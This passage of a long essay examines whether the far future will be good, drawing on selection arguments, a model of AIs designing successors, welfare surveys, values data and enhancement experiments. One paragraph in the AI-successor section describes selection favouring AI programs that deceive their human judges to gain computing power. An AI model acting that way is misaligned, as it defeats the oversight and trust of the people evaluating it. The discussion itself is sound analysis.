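Selection doesn't have to favour selfish aims. Suppose a woman wants to fill the universe with happy people, and her neighbour wants to fill it with copies of himself. If she spends everything on making people happy today, he will eventually own the universe. So she has the same reasons he does to stay alive, save money and defend her property, and she can spend her wealth on happy people later. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi traces this argument to Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano.

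Animals can't plan far ahead, so evolution could only give them direct urges to eat and breed. People plan further ahead, but their children don't reliably share their values. A charity that outlives its founder has to hire staff, who gradually pull it back towards the values of the people available for hire. Agents that could plan over centuries and choose their successors' values would have neither problem.

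Among such agents, selection would favour patience. Suppose everyone earns 5% a year on their wealth, but patient people spend 1% of it each year and impatient people spend 3%. If patient people start with 1% of all wealth, they will own half after about 237 years. *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach* quotes a more extreme example from Hanson, in which an investment that returns 2% a year would grow by a factor of 10<sup>100</sup> in 12,000 years, even after allowing for a 99.9% chance that nobody ever receives it. No real economy could pay this out, since the visible universe contains far fewer than 10<sup>100</sup> atoms, but patient investors could still end up with nearly all the wealth that did exist.

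People who mainly want comfort for themselves in the next few decades would therefore lose influence to people who care about the distant future. Optimists add that our wishes for the distant future are kinder than our everyday ones. A man who cheats on his taxes, for example, probably doesn't want a large part of the galaxy used for his benefit in a thousand years. Altruists could also supply most of the good in the future with only a small share of its resources, because self-interested people have little reason to create large, happy populations.

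But patience is compatible with almost any long-term aim. A dynasty that wants its enemies' descendants to serve it forever has as much reason to save as a philanthropist. Selection for patience would remove many selfish desires but wouldn't favour kindness over other long-term aims, so the outcome would depend on how common each long-term aim was at the start.

Christiano suggests that machines could hold each owner's share of the world steady, but this faces Tomasik's objections that investments fail and revolutions redistribute property. Both are also forms of selection. Suppose an investment is equally likely to gain 50% or lose 40% in a year. Its average return is 5%, but a good year followed by a bad one leaves the investor with 90% of what she had. Anyone who puts all their wealth into it year after year will almost certainly lose nearly everything. An altruist who values the millionth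 happy planet as much as the first might still keep accepting the bet, because the expected number of happy planets keeps rising. Selection would usually eliminate her and keep more cautious investors. Revolutions would favour people who are good at seizing property, whether or not they are patient.

### When winning has a price

The case for patience relies on what its supporters call the strategy-stealing assumption, that agents with good values can copy whatever their most successful rivals do. A utilitarian and a paperclip maximiser might save, trade and fight in the same way for a million years, and differ only in what they finally made. Competition would then determine how agents behaved in the meantime, but not whose aims survived.

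The assumption fails if someone wants growth for its own sake. "Locust-like" agents, for example, would want only to expand and use up resources as fast as possible. If burning everything in a galaxy made departing ships 1% faster, a utilitarian would refuse to do it because it would leave nothing to support happy people, and a paperclip maximiser would refuse because it would leave nothing to make into paperclips. These two could agree not to race, but the locust-like agents would have no reason to join the agreement because they would lose nothing they value by racing.

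If the others left for a distant galaxy ten years earlier, locust-like agents travelling 1% faster would overtake them after about a thousand years. The advantage would be smaller if everyone could travel at close to the speed of light, and would matter less if settlers could easily defend a galaxy.

Good values may put an agent at a disadvantage in other ways. An agent who refuses to lie or torture has fewer strategies to choose from, and so does one who has to protect fragile human bodies. One who takes time to consider whether a plan would cause suffering may lose to one who doesn't.

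Keeping one's values can also slow growth. An emperor who sends out only governors he has tested for loyalty may found ten colonies while a careless rival founds a hundred. Many of the rival's colonies will rebel, but they may still influence history more than the loyal ten. If checking successors reduced growth by 1% per period, careless agents could go from 1% of all resources to half in the same 462 periods as before. By then they might share no aims, because each generation would have let its successors' values diverge. The outcome could look much like the random drift in the neutrality argument, even though selection had caused it.

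But there is also pressure to preserve values, since agents that copy themselves faithfully leave more agents like themselves. The most successful lineages might preserve their values fairly well but not perfectly. One writer who defends this possibility isn't confident that competition will keep shaping values indefinitely, but puts the chance at no less than 30%.

Complete decoupling becomes more likely if checking successors takes almost no time or resources, as might be the case with the digital copying and error correction that Forethought describes. It also becomes more likely once little unclaimed territory is left, because there is then less to gain by rushing. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that values, institutions and the distribution of resources could be locked in this century, which would end the competition between values early.

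### AIs that design their successors

Harris's paper models mathematically how selection works when successors can be very different from their parents. Mutations in DNA are small, random and approximately reversible, but an AI might design a successor that has almost nothing in common with it, and that successor's descendants are unlikely to return to the original design. Harris therefore represents possible programs as an infinite tree in which no design occurs twice. Each program has fixed probabilities of designing various successors. Humans decide how much computing power each program's successors receive, and this amount is the program's fitness.

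His central quantity is the *lineage exponent*, the long-run growth rate of everything descended from a program. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.2. A's lineage triples in the first generation and then stops growing, whereas B's grows by 20% every generation and overtakes it in the seventh. Harris proves that if the lower limit of one group's long-run growth rate exceeds the upper limit for the rest of the population, that group's share approaches 100%. The group with a 1% growth advantage is a simple case, with growth rates of 1.01 and 1.

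Harris shows that fitness need not rise over time. If every program designs only one successor, and each successor is a little worse than its parent, fitness can fall to zero. To rule this out, he adds two assumptions. Fitness has an upper limit, and every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which has the same fitness and only ever makes more copies like itself. Average fitness then converges to the highest level that any program in the tree can reach or approach.

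The proof starts by choosing a level slightly below that maximum. Some program above this level will eventually appear and produce a locked copy, whose line then grows at a constant rate forever. Harris shows that everything outside the group of locked programs above the chosen level grows more slowly than this line, so the group takes over. The same argument works for any level closer to the maximum.

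This also means that nearly the whole population eventually consists of locked copies. Something like goal preservation can therefore spread even if no program aims to preserve its goals, because exact copies keep whatever made the original successful. But Harris assumes that exact copying is always possible and that a program's fitness never changes. Locked copies might lose if an old design becomes less useful as its rivals improve.

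High fitness is desirable only to the extent that humans reward desirable traits. If a program can gain computing power both by being useful and by deceiving the people who judge it, and the two gains add together, evolution favours programs that do both. Harris suggests that basing reproduction on objective performance at a well-defined task, instead of on human judgment, may help. He also proves that average usefulness converges to the level expected of the fittest programs, provided that expected usefulness varies smoothly with fitness and is bounded. This result would no longer hold if a single rogue program could do unlimited harm, however rare such programs became.

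The model also leaves out communication between AIs, and its programs can't change how they design successors in response to one another or to people. It therefore doesn't cover agreements or races with locust-like agents. It measures usefulness only by what humans gain, so the theorems would hold whether the programs were happy, miserable or unconscious.

### Could anyone stop it?

Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The spread of farming may be an example. Early farmers were less well nourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from each piece of land. Their populations grew larger, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years hunter-gatherers fled, died or took up farming, and humanity could never have got together to decide which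 life it preferred.

Assadi describes three conditions, any of which might prevent this from happening again:

- **World government.** A world state could ban practices that give an advantage but have results nobody wants. Political units have tended to get larger throughout history, but no state has ever ruled the whole world, and even one that lasted a million years would cover only a small part of the time available.
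- **Strong coordination.** Independent groups could agree not to compete in harmful ways. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They enforced the system themselves.
- **Strong defensive advantage.** If defence is much easier than attack, people can ignore their competitors. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands could do this for as long as farmers had no ships that could reach them.

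Technology could make coordination easier or harder. Rival powers might build machines together to enforce their treaties, but each would have to trust that the other had not hidden anything in the design. In 2015 a programming contest asked entrants to write nuclear inspection software that looked innocent but secretly helped one side cheat. The winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a warhead.

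If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these conditions, its probability is at least:

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given that) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given both)

Someone who thinks each condition has an even chance of holding when the earlier ones fail gets a probability of at least 12.5%. She would need to be about 80% confident in each to get the bound below 1%. These figures assume that humanity survives and keeps control of its AIs for long enough. The true probability could be higher, since a world government might exist and still fail to act.

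Under the strategy-stealing assumption, patient agents could keep their aims while competing as hard as anyone, which seems to make this bound too high. But their patience would still depend on at least one of Assadi's conditions, perhaps not until much later, because at some point they would have to stop expanding and spend what they had saved. If defence were weak and nobody enforced agreements, rivals who kept expanding could then take it from them. In tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies out of one another's reach, which might provide the necessary defence.

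Recent history may make competition look weaker than it is. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer and would probably make their economies more competitive. They can do this because most people now live far above subsistence. Assadi warns that this margin could disappear if wealth stops growing and population doesn't. Technology also now changes so quickly that there is little time for the institutions best suited to it to win out, but there would be more time if progress slowed.

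Preventing an evolutionary future could be worse than living in one. A world government might become a tyranny. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a totalitarian world state could be unusually stable because its rulers would have no successful neighbour to envy or keep up with. They could therefore hold on to power by avoiding all change.

### When competitors become friends

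A world of continued competition might be better than Hanson's prediction suggests. In a keynote talk at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025, Millidge argued that affection, play and a sense of fairness came from fierce competition. A group whose members help each other can defeat individuals who fight alone. Anger at cheats helps keep such a group together, and curiosity helps its members learn.

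He also doubts that competition would make everyone the same. Plankton compete intensely for sunlight in water that is much the same everywhere, yet they are extremely diverse. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it, which reduces its advantage. A strategy that succeeds while rare may fail once everyone has learned to counter it.

Two merchants can illustrate how competition leads to cooperation. Each gains 3 from an honest deal. A merchant who cheats an honest partner gains 5, and the partner gets nothing. If both cheat, each gains 1. Each does best by cheating if they never expect to meet again. But suppose they have a probability *w* of meeting again after each deal, and once either has cheated, both cheat forever. A merchant who is always honest with an honest partner can expect 3/(1 − *w*) in total, and one who cheats from the start can expect 5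 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Honesty earns more if *w* is more than one half.

Millidge thinks values like ours depend on agents having roughly equal power, gaining from working together, communicating, and remembering who cheated. Agents must also find it too difficult to calculate exactly when cheating would benefit them, so that general rules such as "don't steal" save them effort. AIs might not meet these conditions. One might become too powerful to need partners, or several might merge instead of trading. If AIs could read each other's minds, cheating might become impossible, and they would no longer need many of the values that people use to control cheating. If they could calculate every consequence, they might cooperate perfectly without any moral rules.

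Commenters on the published transcript raised a more basic objection, that AIs could keep their promises without feeling affection, just as the merchants can trade without liking each other. Companies already protect their reputations and honour contracts, but a world of companies with nobody inside them would have no value. Cooperation also tends to leave out anyone who has nothing to offer. Chickens can't punish farmers or refuse to trade with them, and humans might be in the same position among much more capable AIs. An AI that could expand by running more copies of itself might not even need other AIs.

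Millidge has a good argument that competitors will often cooperate, but a weaker one that they will be kind. His conditions help most if the agents who meet them are conscious and the powerful still depend on the weak for something.

### Good, bad and neutral results of selection

Even very weak selection eventually outweighs random drift if it keeps pushing in the same direction, because random changes mostly cancel out. Suppose a value becomes stronger or weaker by one unit at random in each generation, and selection always adds 0.01 units in the same direction. After 100 generations, the random changes will typically have moved the value about 10 units one way or the other, and selection will have moved it 1 unit. After 10,000 generations, each will have moved it about 100 units. After a million, drift will have moved it about 1,000 units and selection 10,000.

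A future shaped by competition would be neutral in value if competition removed experience altogether. Assadi mentions Nick Bostrom's suggestion that digital minds might lose consciousness if it didn't help them compete. But fast growth alone doesn't make a future neutral. Even locust-like agents would need to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and defeat their rivals, and if any mind that can model itself is conscious, their universe would be full of experience. It might also be as varied and violent as a rainforest. The writer who gives continued competition at least a 30% chance guesses that a future controlled by the AIs it would produce would be about a tenth as good as one controlled by humans.

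Whether such a future was good or bad would depend largely on what motivated its inhabitants to work. Assadi notes that digital workers might evolve to take more joy in their jobs or to be more afraid of doing them badly. Selection would favor whichever made them slightly more productive, so the economy could fill with happy workers or frightened ones without anyone intending either outcome. The future could also be good if patient altruists kept a secure share of resources, or bad if the most successful groups were those that exploited anyone too weak to resist.

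Random change might produce about as many joyful workers as frightened ones, but selection would favor whichever feeling made workers more productive. If fear gave a 1% advantage, frightened workers would grow from half the population to 99% in about 462 generations. If we have no idea which feeling is more productive, we could give good and bad outcomes equal odds. But people could investigate this question of psychology and engineering, and even modest evidence could move the expected value far from zero.

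## What history shows about welfare and changing values

Models of drift and selection describe what could happen to our descendants. Another approach is to assume that past trends will continue. Trends in welfare and in values need separate treatment because suffering can grow while values become kinder, as with factory farming.

### Adding up the present

The simplest forecast is that the future will be a larger version of today's world. Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider this forecast before they turn to the argument from intention. They imagine that humanity as we know it settles space, and add up the welfare of humans, farmed animals and wild animals.

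They think total human welfare is probably positive. Most people say they are fairly content and have more good feelings than bad ones from day to day. Suicide accounts for only 1.7% of deaths in the United States. But someone can think her life is worth living even if it contains more bad than good. The misery of the worst-off might also be intense enough to outweigh everyone else's milder happiness.

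The record looks worse for animals. In 2018, Brauner and Grosse-Holz put the number of farmed animals alive at three to four land animals and about 13 fish for every human. With eight billion people, that would be roughly 24 to 32 billion land animals and 100 billion fish. The number of land animals slaughtered each year is higher, at more than 70 billion, because many live for only weeks or months. About 93% of farmed animals are on factory farms, where Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the average life is probably bad.

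For every human, there are about 10,000 wild vertebrates and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders. Most small animals die a painful death soon after birth. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the total welfare of wild animals is very uncertain, but probably negative according to most views on which welfare matters.

The answer then depends on how much each creature counts. Brauner and Grosse-Holz built a model in which a future in space has positive value if they weight each creature by its number of neurons, and negative value if they weight it by the square root of that number. Suppose, for example, that settlers take 100,000 insects with them for every person, and each insect has a millionth as many neurons as a person. Together, those insects count for a tenth of a person by neuron count, but for a hundred people by the square root, because each insect then counts for a thousandth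 of a person.

The mix of creatures could also change. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect fewer animals per human in future, partly because meat substitutes may become cheaper than farmed meat. But meat consumption per person has been rising for over fifty years. They conclude that we can't tell whether the future would be good or bad by extrapolating from the present.

### How many human lives are bad?

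Even the human part of the sum is less certain than it looks. Much of the evidence comes from asking people to place their lives on an imaginary ladder, from 0 for the worst possible life for them to 10 for the best. In 2020 the average answer was about 5.1, across 142 countries with 95% of the world's population. These answers don't show how many lives are good, because the question doesn't identify which rung is the neutral point, where a life has zero value.

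Researchers have tried to estimate the neutral point by surveying people. *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) collects eight results, which range from 0.56 to 6.05 and average 2.82. Most of the samples are small. Seventy people in Ghana and Kenya answered one version of the question and 79 people in the UK answered another, though the largest survey had 1,800 respondents in Brazil, China and the UK.

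The table combines five of these results with an estimate of how the world's people were spread along the ladder in 2020.

| What the researchers asked about | Neutral point | Share of people below it |
|---|---|---|
| When a rung is worse than dying (Ghana and Kenya) | 0.56 | about 4% |
| When life is no longer worth living (UK) | 1.26 | about 9% |
| Policies that save people from dying (Brazil, China and UK) | 2.39 | about 18% |
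| Where satisfied and dissatisfied balance (UK) | 5.30 | about 51% |
| The lowest acceptable level for living another year (probably UK) | 6.05 | about 60% |

These shares are rough because the people who chose the neutral points were not the people who placed themselves on the ladder, the surveys didn't all use the same scale, and people in different countries may understand the rungs differently. Still, the choice of question makes a large difference. With either of the two highest neutral points, the average person is below neutral.

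Dupret and Plant explain that people give higher answers when asked about neutral wellbeing than when asked about death or whether life is worth living. They also think the right neutral point may depend on what wellbeing is. A hedonist has a good reason to choose the middle of a *happiness* scale, where someone is neither happy nor unhappy. If wellbeing is a person's own judgement of her life, she may be entitled to decide where that life stops being worth continuing. She might choose 2 on a satisfaction scale because she expects a life at that level to contain about as much happiness as unhappiness.

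A neutral point of 0 on the satisfaction scale implies that even a life of constant agony can't be bad, while a neutral point of 5 implies that extending the lives of many people alive today would be bad. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill tentatively suggests that about 10% of people have lives below neutral. This guess is reasonable if the questions about death are the right ones to ask, but it would be far too low on the other approach.

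### Asking people about their own lives

Surveys can avoid having to define a neutral point by asking people directly whether their lives contain more happiness or more suffering. In chapter 9 of *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill describes a survey in which 40% of Americans said they had more happiness, 16% said more suffering, and 44% said about the same of each. Nine per cent wished they had never been born. A survey in India produced similar results.

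People who said they had more happiness than unhappiness outnumbered those who said the opposite by more than two to one. But the largest group put themselves near zero, so the average depends heavily on how good or bad the other lives were, which the survey didn't measure. People summing up their whole lives also have to rely on memory, and may remember a wedding better than their daily commute.

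MacAskill describes other studies that dealt with the memory problem by contacting people at random times of day. Researchers asked them whether they would like to skip to the end of what they were doing, if this had no bad consequences. *40% of the average life isn't worth living* (2022) explains that the task would still get done, so someone making tea could blink and find herself drinking it. On average, people chose to skip 40% of their waking hours, or almost six and a half hours a day.

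The title of that blog post overstates the evidence. A man may skip a mildly pleasant train journey because he can't wait to see his daughter at the other end, which is very different from wishing he had never lived. When the researchers also considered how good or bad the experiences were, the bad ones cancelled out nearly 60% of the good, so the balance was still positive on average. For more than a tenth of people, though, the bad outweighed the good.

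That balance may be too optimistic for people in general. Fast Company Middle East quotes MacAskill's warning that the participants were wealthier and better educated than average, and that the results don't represent prisoners or homeless people. The blogger couldn't find the original study, so the details are hard to check.

The balance also depends on how much weight we give bad experiences. If someone has 10 units of good experience and 6 of bad, the total is +4, but it falls to roughly zero if suffering matters about 1.7 times as much as the researchers' scale assumed. Socrethics, a philosophy website, includes the objection that standard ways of adding up wellbeing ignore this kind of asymmetry. Surveys can help measure how much pain and pleasure people feel, but they can't determine how much each should count.

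### Progress for some, harm for others

How good lives are today would matter less if lives were reliably getting better. *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (Anthis, 2022) gives evidence for and against this. Violence, oppression, disease and poverty have declined, especially since the Enlightenment, and people's stated values have improved along with their behaviour. If we don't know exactly why this happened, the trend may be a better guide to the future than an abstract argument.

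But happiness has not clearly risen with wealth. In the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, happiness has changed little since 1972 apart from a dip during the Covid-19 pandemic. Internationally, wellbeing improved in about as many countries as it got worse between 2005–2008 and 2016–2018. It rose in China and most formerly Communist countries but fell in the United States, India, Brazil and Mexico. People may get used to better conditions. For example, a family that moves into a bigger house may soon compare it with a neighbour's. Anthis points out that adaptation alone doesn't make the future bad, because the level of wellbeing people return to may still be above zero.

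Humanity also has a long record of harming other people, farmed animals and wild animals. Anthis regards factory farming and the suffering of wild animals as the largest sources of harm today. People don't intend this suffering, but they could do much more to prevent it and mostly choose not to.

The two records are consistent once we consider who benefited. Workers could strike and citizens could riot or vote, so employers and rulers often had something to gain by treating them better. Anthis notes that extending human rights can also enlarge the supply of labour. Chickens could offer no comparable benefit in return for better treatment. Most progress has therefore reached beings who could speak up for themselves, or who resembled those who could.

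A forecast depends mainly on whether most future beings will resemble farmed animals or citizens of democracies. Anthis thinks many of them may be small, strange minds without political power, in which case the history of farming is more relevant than the history of democracy. The history of democracy is a better guide if most of them can leave when treated badly or bargain for better treatment. Anthis also weighs many other arguments and concludes that the expected value of humanity's expansion is not highly positive.

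### Values that rise and spread apart

Optimists can reply that welfare will eventually catch up with our values, because people who become more compassionate will extend that compassion to animals and other minds. This reply depends on whether values are moving in one direction.

The best evidence comes from the World Values Survey, which has asked people about religion, family, politics and morality since 1981. Researchers use it to measure "emancipative" values, which favour individual freedom over obedience to the group. People with these values are more likely to accept divorce and less likely to think that children should above all be obedient.

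*Cultures and Persons* reports that emancipative values rose in almost all nations sampled, fastest in knowledge economies and slowest in traditional ones. In one analysis of 49 nations, wealth and these values each predicted a later rise in the other. Some of the early figures were estimates, because many countries had not taken part in the first surveys. *Emancipating Sexuality*, which compares 81 to 93 societies using surveys from 1981 to 2008, also finds a rising trend. The next survey round, from 2011 to 2014, strongly confirmed it.

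Yet countries' values have also grown further apart. Researchers examined answers from about 400,000 people in 76 countries that had taken part in the survey at least twice between 1981 and 2022. They measured how widely the countries' average answers were spread on 40 questions about values that had appeared in all seven rounds. The spread grew on 27 of them, more than doubling on whether homosexuality is justifiable and growing by 42% on whether children should learn obedience. Countries in the same region, however, became more alike.

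Some countries moved in opposite directions. When Australians first took part, 39% of them named obedience as an important quality in children, compared with 32% of Pakistanis. In the latest figures, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did.

The gap between countries can also grow when they move in the same direction. Income per head roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. The gap between them widened from 0.20 to 0.30, though acceptance grew by about half in each place. An optimist could conclude that both societies are changing in the same way, with Canada further along, while a pessimist could answer that neither wealth nor contact with the rest of the world had brought them closer together.

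This divergence is evidence against the idea that trade, education and shared media will soon give everyone the same values. It is weaker evidence about moral convergence, because few people answer a survey after hearing the best arguments on every side. The divergence has also slowed, and the World Values Survey dates its next round to 2024–2026, so newer answers may show a different pattern.

The surveys are weaker still as evidence of steady *moral progress*. They measure change, and someone has to decide whether the change is for the better. A Pakistani father who values obedience may think Australia is in decline. Similarly, Anthis argues that many of our ancestors would have been unhappy with how morality changed after their deaths. And emancipative values mostly concern how people treat other people, so they could spread even as people ate more meat.

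### Why a trend is a weak guide

Even if values have improved for several centuries, that is very little evidence about the next few million years. Brauner and Grosse-Holz compare about 200 years of industrial history with the 500 million years that life might continue on Earth. Extrapolating from the first to the second is like predicting an eighty-year life from its first 17 minutes.

Tomasik's example of the mammal that expects tails to keep getting longer shows that more data might not help us predict whether a trend will continue. The mammal has about 16 million years of records, going back to the extinction of the dinosaurs, while we have perhaps a few centuries of growing compassion. Tomasik invented the trend in tails, but a confident forecast about real mammals would also have been wrong, because apes, including humans, lost their tails.

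The mammal's mistake is to extend a trend without asking what caused it. Tails might grow longer because they help an animal balance in trees, and the trend could end once its descendants lived on the ground. Growing compassion might depend on wealth, peace or the usefulness of educated workers. If one of these causes disappeared, several centuries of progress would give us little reason to expect more. We could make a better forecast by understanding the causes and showing that they would last, rather than by relying on the length of the trend.

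Tomasik links the error to the "end-of-history illusion", people's tendency to expect less change in the future than they have seen in the past. He thinks our descendants may become as different from us, in values as well as bodies, as we are from mammals of 50 million years ago.

All recorded moral change has happened in people with much the same brain. A missionary could persuade a village to worship a new god, but he couldn't remove the villagers' attachment to their children. History therefore contains no example of the kind of change the neutrality argument is about.

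### What has stayed the same

The strongest reply in favour of continuity is that some values have not changed. Medieval peasants might be horrified by modern attitudes to sex and religion, but they would recognise a mother's grief, a broken promise or a friend's loyalty. People in very different cultures treat suffering as bad, care for their children and admire those who help their neighbours. Tomasik accepts that some core principles have been fairly stable, and Anthis mentions the similarities between value systems as a possible sign that moral views converge.

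Some statistical evidence also suggests that values last. The *Supplementary Materials* to *What We Owe The Future* summarise a review of seven economics papers on how people's experiences and values affect their descendants several generations later. The review finds moderate evidence of long-term effects passed down through families.

However, several generations are too few to test the random-walk model. Even with nothing to pull values back, the overlap in that model is still 0.90 after a hundred generations, or about 2,500 years, which covers much of the history of written moral philosophy. A civilisation that was slowly losing everything it cared about could look quite stable over that time.

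Norms that recur in distant cultures are better evidence. The first Australians and the ancestors of modern Europeans lived largely apart for about 50,000 years, or 2,000 generations. If the values of both peoples had drifted at random at the model's rate, the expected overlap between them would have fallen to about 0.02. With a fixed component of 0.3, it would be about 0.31. Nobody has measured the real overlap, but it seems far higher than random drift at this rate would leave. Either values drift much more slowly than the model assumes, or something pulls them back.

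Shared norms don't guarantee that people will treat everyone well. Ancient slave owners loved their children and condemned cruelty to friends, and saw no contradiction in selling someone else's child. Concern for one's own group is the norm that recurs most reliably, but who counts as part of the group has changed a great deal. Our descendants could keep caring about their friends and family for a million years and still be indifferent to most of the minds they created.

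Tomasik thinks distant peoples share norms partly because they have similar brains, which evolve slowly and can't change their whole structure at once. If he is right, these shared norms are good evidence of continuity only for descendants who don't modify the relevant parts of their brains.

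## Surveys and experiments on what people would change in themselves

Descendants might not want to change the parts of the brain that make them care about each other. They can't be surveyed, but psychologists have asked people today what they would change in themselves with a pill or an implant. The neutrality argument assumes that people who can modify themselves will do so repeatedly, so widespread refusal would count against it.

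### Few people want a kindness pill

*Preferences for psychological enhancements* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) reports four studies of whether young, healthy people would take drugs to enhance their own social, emotional and cognitive traits. Participants rated how fundamental each of 19 traits was to a person's identity. Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) lists the traits in order of these ratings, with reflexes and rote memory at the bottom and empathy and kindness at the top.

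*Putting a Price on Empathy* (Carter, 2015) reports that people were least willing to enhance the traits they saw as most fundamental. Only 13% would enhance their empathy and 9% their kindness, the lowest figures for any trait. Their most common worry was that they would no longer be authentic. People who found an enhancement morally acceptable were more likely to want it legal, but finding it acceptable hardly predicted whether they would take it themselves.

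Turning down a pill that would make them kinder doesn't show that people would refuse to become less kind, because they may have different reasons for turning it down. Some may think that changing their kindness would make them someone else. Others may think they are kind enough already and would rather have a better memory. A study of 800 people by Jessie Sun and Geoffrey Goodwin, as described by the British Psychological Society, supports the second explanation, since moral traits such as honesty and compassion were not a priority for people who wanted to change themselves.

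The reason matters when edits have side effects. The first man would refuse an implant that improved his concentration but made him slightly colder, while the second might accept it.

People aren't indifferent to moral improvement, though, and Sun and Goodwin's result may partly reflect how they asked. *New study provides insights on people's motivations to be moral* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2023) describes later work by Sun and her colleagues on how people imagine becoming more moral and why they would want to. Participants' main motive was their own benefit. One of the two samples was 954 visitors to a website about morality, who probably care about the subject more than most people.

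The reluctance to change fundamental traits may also be easy to overcome. People became more interested in changing a fundamental trait when an advertising slogan said a drug would enable their real selves rather than enhance them, and they no longer preferred to change less fundamental traits. The makers of the antidepressant Paxil used a similar slogan, "gets you back to being you". Carter points out that the experiment used social comfort, which people see as less central than kindness, so the same slogan might not persuade people to take a drug that makes them kinder.

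### Changing other people, and changing what is normal

In *Moral attitudes and willingness to induce cognitive enhancement and repair*, Medaglia, Yaden and colleagues (2018) looked for the same reluctance with a device instead of a drug. They told 894 online participants about "Ceremode", an imaginary brain stimulator that improves one ability at a time without side effects. About half decided whether to use it on themselves, and the rest decided whether to use it on others. The abilities were the eight most central and the eight least central from the earlier list.

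Overall, people were no less willing to alter central traits than peripheral ones. But those who decided for others were much more willing to alter central traits than those who decided for themselves. A wish to help the injured may explain part of this, because half the questions were about repairing an ability after brain damage.

This finding weakens the argument that people's reluctance to change themselves will prevent value drift. Parents, or whoever designs a new digital mind, choose traits for somebody else. A mother who would never alter her own capacity for empathy might still alter her daughter's, so values could change between generations even if nobody ever edited themselves. Parents may be more cautious than these participants, though, who were deciding for people in general and not for their own children.

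*Human Enhancement Technologies* (Immordino, Macis and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey about less intimate changes. In October 2025, 5,556 American adults each read about one imaginary treatment for ageing skin, immunity, or memory and concentration. The treatment carried a 1% risk of side effects, and about 53% said they would adopt it. Making genetic changes inheritable did not reduce adoption, which was 55% for changes that would pass to people's children and 53% for those that wouldn't.

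People cared more about what the treatment was for. In the immunity and memory versions, anyone who declined could name a benefit that would change their mind or say that none would. The share who said none would was 22% when the treatment restored people to a typical level and 32% when it took them beyond that level.

But the typical level can change. Suppose most people can remember a list of seven words, and an implant raises this to twelve. Once most people have the implant, someone who remembers seven has a poor memory by the new standard, and a doctor can offer to restore her to normal. People who accept only repairs could therefore end up with the same enhancements as everyone else, a generation later. The same could happen with a change in what people want, if most of their neighbours had already made it.

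People who refuse to modify themselves would not necessarily stop others from doing it. Only about 6% of participants wanted to prohibit the treatment they read about, and most of those who would never use it did not want it banned. The first people to modify their minds may also be unrepresentative. PsyPost's *Dark personality traits linked to a greater desire to enhance oneself* (2022) describes a study of 450 people in which those with "dark" personality traits were keener to enhance their brain power with technology. If they went first, value drift would start from less kind values than the average person's.

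### Choosing a pleasant illusion

The experiments closest to wireheading use a story by the philosopher Robert Nozick. In 1974 he imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they believed everything was really happening. He expected readers to refuse to plug in, and took this as evidence that people care about more than how their lives feel from the inside.

Most people refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers 2013) reports that 66 of 79 first-year students chose reality when given the story. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 71% of participants rejected the machine in a shorter version that Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven tested in 2018.

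Felipe De Brigard suspected that people were defending the life they already had, and in 2010 he published an experiment that reversed the starting point. As The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a visitor tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program and asks whether you want to be unplugged. De Brigard gave three groups of 24 students different accounts of their real lives. In the group told that they were really in a maximum-security prison, only three students wanted to be unplugged.

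That result alone proves little, because almost any life might seem better than prison. Participants in another version learned only that real life was nothing like the life they knew, and 59% still chose to stay. Basil Smith got a similar result, 71%, from a more varied sample in two countries. But Smith pointed out that anyone who leaves the machine loses everyone they know, so people may choose to stay because they are attached to their friends and not just to what is familiar.

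Weijers tried to remove such distractions one at a time. A cleaner version of Nozick's story raised support for the machine by about 16 percentage points. Asking the students what a stranger should do, instead of what they should do themselves, raised it by another 12. Removing reality's advantage as the stranger's existing life added 12 more, and in this last version 55% favoured the machine.

Weijers (2018) later tested the role of friendship with American adults online and reports the results in *Experience Machine Experiments*. One group considered a machine that would replace their friends and family with improved imitations. Another group considered the same machine after learning that all their friends and family had already entered machines of their own and would be out of reach whether or not the participant entered one.

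| Story | Participants | Favoured the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original | 79 students | 16% |
| Stranger, with neither life as the starting point | 77 students | 55% |
| Cleaner version, for oneself | 140 adults | 42% |
| Same, with friends and family already in machines | 101 adults | 68% |
| Already in the machine, with prison outside | 24 students | 88% |

The two adult samples suggest how artificial pleasure might spread. Imagine that support rises in a straight line from 42% when none of a person's friends and family have entered to 68% when all of them have. The first people to enter would make reality lonelier for the rest, and some of those would follow. If *x* is the share of people in machines, it would settle where:

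*x* = 0.42 + 0.26*x*

Assuming a straight line, this gives about 57%. Weijers asked what would be best for the participants themselves, ignoring the effects on others, so a father who thinks the machine would be best for him might still stay out for his children's sake. People who entered permanently might have no children afterwards, in which case selection would favour those who refused.

Reluctance to leave a familiar life would slow moves both into and out of a world of artificial pleasure. Descendants born into such a world would have grown up with its pleasures and made their friends there. For them, the equivalent of Nozick's offer would be an invitation to leave, and De Brigard's results suggest that many would turn it down. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) gives the example of people who already find meaning in the virtual world Second Life.

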